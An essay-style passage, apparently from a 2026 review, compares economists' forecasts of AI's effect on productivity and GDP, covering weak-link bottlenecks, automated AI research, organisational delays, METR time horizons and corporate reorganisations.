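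Acemoglu has barely changed his mind. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% and GDP by 1 to 1.5% over the next decade, with companies profitably automating about 5% of tasks. He thinks that most studies of AI's benefits cover easy, well-defined tasks that are not typical of the economy, and that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence.

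Acemoglu's point about easy tasks is sound, since coding agents helped more with new code than with old code. But his estimate now looks too low. If AI had raised TFP by 0.3% by mid-2026, more than half of the gain he forecast for the decade came in the first two years. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported effects on revenue and staff that imply a 0.6% gain in 2025 alone. Acemoglu could still be right if those answers overstate the gain and adoption soon stalls, but AI use has been growing quickly.

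### Growth with weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, accepts that AI will become extremely capable but expects its effect on growth to build slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his argument. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. Perhaps growth would have slowed without new technologies on that scale. If so, forecasters who add AI's contribution to a 2% baseline, as Korinek and colleagues do, are assuming that enough other inventions will arrive to sustain that baseline.

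Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain the pattern with "weak links", which resemble the bottlenecks in software development. Each task is essential, and plenty of one is a poor substitute for another. They work out what would happen if machines did some tasks with unlimited productivity while everything else stayed the same:

GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

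Here s is the share of GDP that companies now spend on the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of all paid work, or a third of GDP, which is their rough allowance for cognitive work. The result depends heavily on σ:

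| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in GDP from automating a third of it |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, while Jones's paper with Korinek uses 0.5. Demirer and colleagues' figure for coding, 0.25, favours the lower end, but it describes the steps in producing software, and substitution between whole industries may be easier. Economists have little evidence about this elasticity, which matters about as much to the forecasts as the choice between Acemoglu's inputs and Aghion and Bunel's.

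The formula also leaves out what people would do with free software, such as automating other tasks. Jones and Tonetti's main model allows for this, because in it automation produces more ideas, and ideas allow more automation. They estimate that American business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since 1950 if companies had kept improving their machines but had never used them for new tasks. This supports the view that reorganisation matters, because giving machines new tasks usually means changing people's jobs. But the estimate relies on a rough measurement, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when companies had automated them.

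They simulate two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. In the updated version that Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026), growth in the faster case reaches 13% a year by 2040 and then explodes unless some essential task always needs a person. That case starts with growth of 4.7% a year around 2020, but American output per hour has grown by only 2.3% a year since 2019. The whole economy has therefore not been on that path so far, though it could join it later.

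### Much faster growth from automated research

Forecasts of explosive growth usually start with AI systems that do AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when this progress would keep accelerating. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed set of chips, and each doubling of all the research done so far makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. After one doubling, the same chips can run 2,300 researchers, so the next doubling takes less time and progress speeds up. If each doubling makes the software only 1.7 times as efficient, the chips can run only 1,700 researchers, so the next doubling takes longer and progress slows down. Progress also slows if people still have to do some of the research, because they become the limiting factor.

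METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Extra computing power would also speed up progress, so this estimate does not show whether each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency.

Better AI must then raise output in the rest of the economy. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, concludes that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year in 2030, but faster research contributes very little of this because laboratory work and other physical work hold it back. They say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research speeds up automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside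 reviewer also thought the estimate might be too low.

Economists disagree about whether weak links would prevent explosive growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, human checking of the remaining 1% would hold back growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

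Software companies' experience supports the argument about checking for now, since code review became the bottleneck almost as soon as agents could write code well. But some companies responded by giving most of the reviewing to AI. Whether people must keep doing the last 1% of checking depends on what future AI can do and what the law will allow, so evidence from companies in 2026 can't settle it.

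### Organisational change as the limit

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how soon it affects the economy. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

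Their view fits the studies of companies best, since agents have increased the amount of code far more than that of finished software. It is also compatible with most growth forecasts, because a slow start does not rule out a large effect later. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more over 30 years than the internet did.

### How long the delay might last

The historical argument for a long delay is that companies were slow to redesign their work even after a technology had proved itself. American factories began installing motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. In 1987 Solow still could not see the computer's effect in the productivity statistics, and the surge began in 1995. Jones says each technology changed the economy over about 50 years, and points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race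 between prototypes.

Acemoglu argues that the more transformative a technology is, the more slowly it changes the economy. His example is speech recognition. According to Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he published in July, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from it over the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems.

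Acemoglu and Jones both chose slow examples, and much of the delay came before companies could get the technology cheaply. Where hydroelectric plants supplied cheap power, the industries that needed it most pulled ahead within about ten years. Firms that bought computers had their largest gains after five to seven years, and Wal-Mart's competitors raised their productivity by 28% in four years. Once companies can easily buy a technology, five to ten years is a better guide than 50 to how long the productivity gains will take.

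Companies can buy AI easily and need no new building to use it. About three years after ChatGPT appeared, 69% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were using AI. Electric motors took roughly 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to just over half. But many of these firms use AI only lightly, and Korinek and colleagues' figure of one task instance in ten is closer to what matters for output. So AI has reached companies much faster than motors did, but it has spread through their work more slowly than headlines suggest.

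AI also improves while companies are adapting to it. In METR's small trial, people using a newer Anthropic model worked 1.8 times as fast as those using an older one, with no reorganisation. But improvement can also delay redesign. A company that expects much better agents in a year has a reason to wait, and one that has just hired more people to review code may find that the next model makes the extra reviewers unnecessary.

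AI's most important advantage over earlier technologies is that it may be able to do some of the redesign of work itself. People had to redesign factory floors to suit electric motors, whereas agents can write tests, translate old programs and do the first review of new code. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports that Alex Imas and his co-authors distinguish competence at single tasks from the ability to coordinate work within a firm. AI that could decide who needs which information and chase late work would replace much of what managers spend years reorganising. It still could not make a regulator approve a bank's new lending process or persuade customers to switch to it.

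Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the delay is already ending. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and his view that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. That view was premature, since output per hour grew at an annual rate of only about 1.3% that winter. His own J-curve model also gives reason to doubt that the gains have arrived so early. In that model, official figures overstate growth only when hidden investment slows, but Carollo and colleagues found that companies' spending on data centres had climbed sharply.

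National statistics can't yet show which forecast is right, because GDP in Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differs by no more than a few tenths of a percent up to mid-2026. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The share of work that people do with AI should distinguish the scenarios sooner. It would have to reach about 4% by the start of 2030 in the modest scenario and 12% in the substantial one.

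### Why capability and productivity forecasts can miss in opposite directions

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI itself. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July.

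The best-known measure of AI agents has risen just as fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR reported in November that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, described the same pace and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November.

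If this pace lasted two more years, models would complete 2,700-hour tasks half the time, which is more than a year of one person's work. That would not show that an agent could replace a year of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and the 27-hour figure comes from ones with checkable answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the trend as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

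Productivity depends on how much work AI can do multiplied by the share of that work companies use it for, so a forecaster can underestimate the first and overestimate the second. Suppose someone predicts that within two years AI will be able to do 20% of the economy's work and companies will use it for half of that, or 10% of all work. Instead, AI can do 40%, but companies use it for only a tenth of that, or 4% of all work. The forecaster's estimate of the work done with AI is two and a half times too large, even though AI can do twice as much as predicted.

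Something like this seems to have happened in 2026, when models beat predictions but British firms reported slower productivity gains from AI than their executives had forecast. Underestimating the models doesn't always go with overestimating the productivity gain, though. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of the gain was probably too low as well.

AI companies' revenue is a cost to their customers, so it does not show how productive those customers are. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code grew far faster than the number of pull requests.

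### What company reorganisations add to a forecast

Retooling is most useful for estimating how fast companies can adopt AI. Meta went from a pilot of five small teams in 2025 to at least 11 units organised the same way by June 2026. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests. These are technology companies with modern systems and staff who were keen to use agents, so their pace is roughly the fastest a forecaster should assume for banks, hospitals or manufacturers. Forecasts that treat the pace of software companies as typical would reach the extreme scenario's share of work far too early.

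Reorganisations also show what companies spend and lose when they adopt AI. Korinek and colleagues assume a path for adoption and do not model what companies spend on redesigning their work. Block's restructuring cost roughly $120,000 for each job it cut, and Meta's staff have spent more time dealing with major failures. A forecaster could use such evidence to estimate how much output companies lose during the change, and so how deep and long the initial dip in a J-curve is likely to be. The estimate would be much better if companies published the hours their staff spend on training and redesign.

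Reorganisations are very weak evidence of how large the eventual gain will be. In the formula, TFP depends on how far the cost of a task falls, regardless of whether AI replaces workers or helps them do more. Suppose one call centre replaces all 100 of its staff with an AI system that answers the same calls for 5% less. Another keeps its 100 staff, who use AI to handle 40% more calls, so the labour cost of each call falls by 29% (1 − 1/1.4). Some economists call the first case "so-so automation", because AI replaces the workers but saves little. A forecaster who judged AI by layoffs would wrongly expect the first company to have the larger gain.
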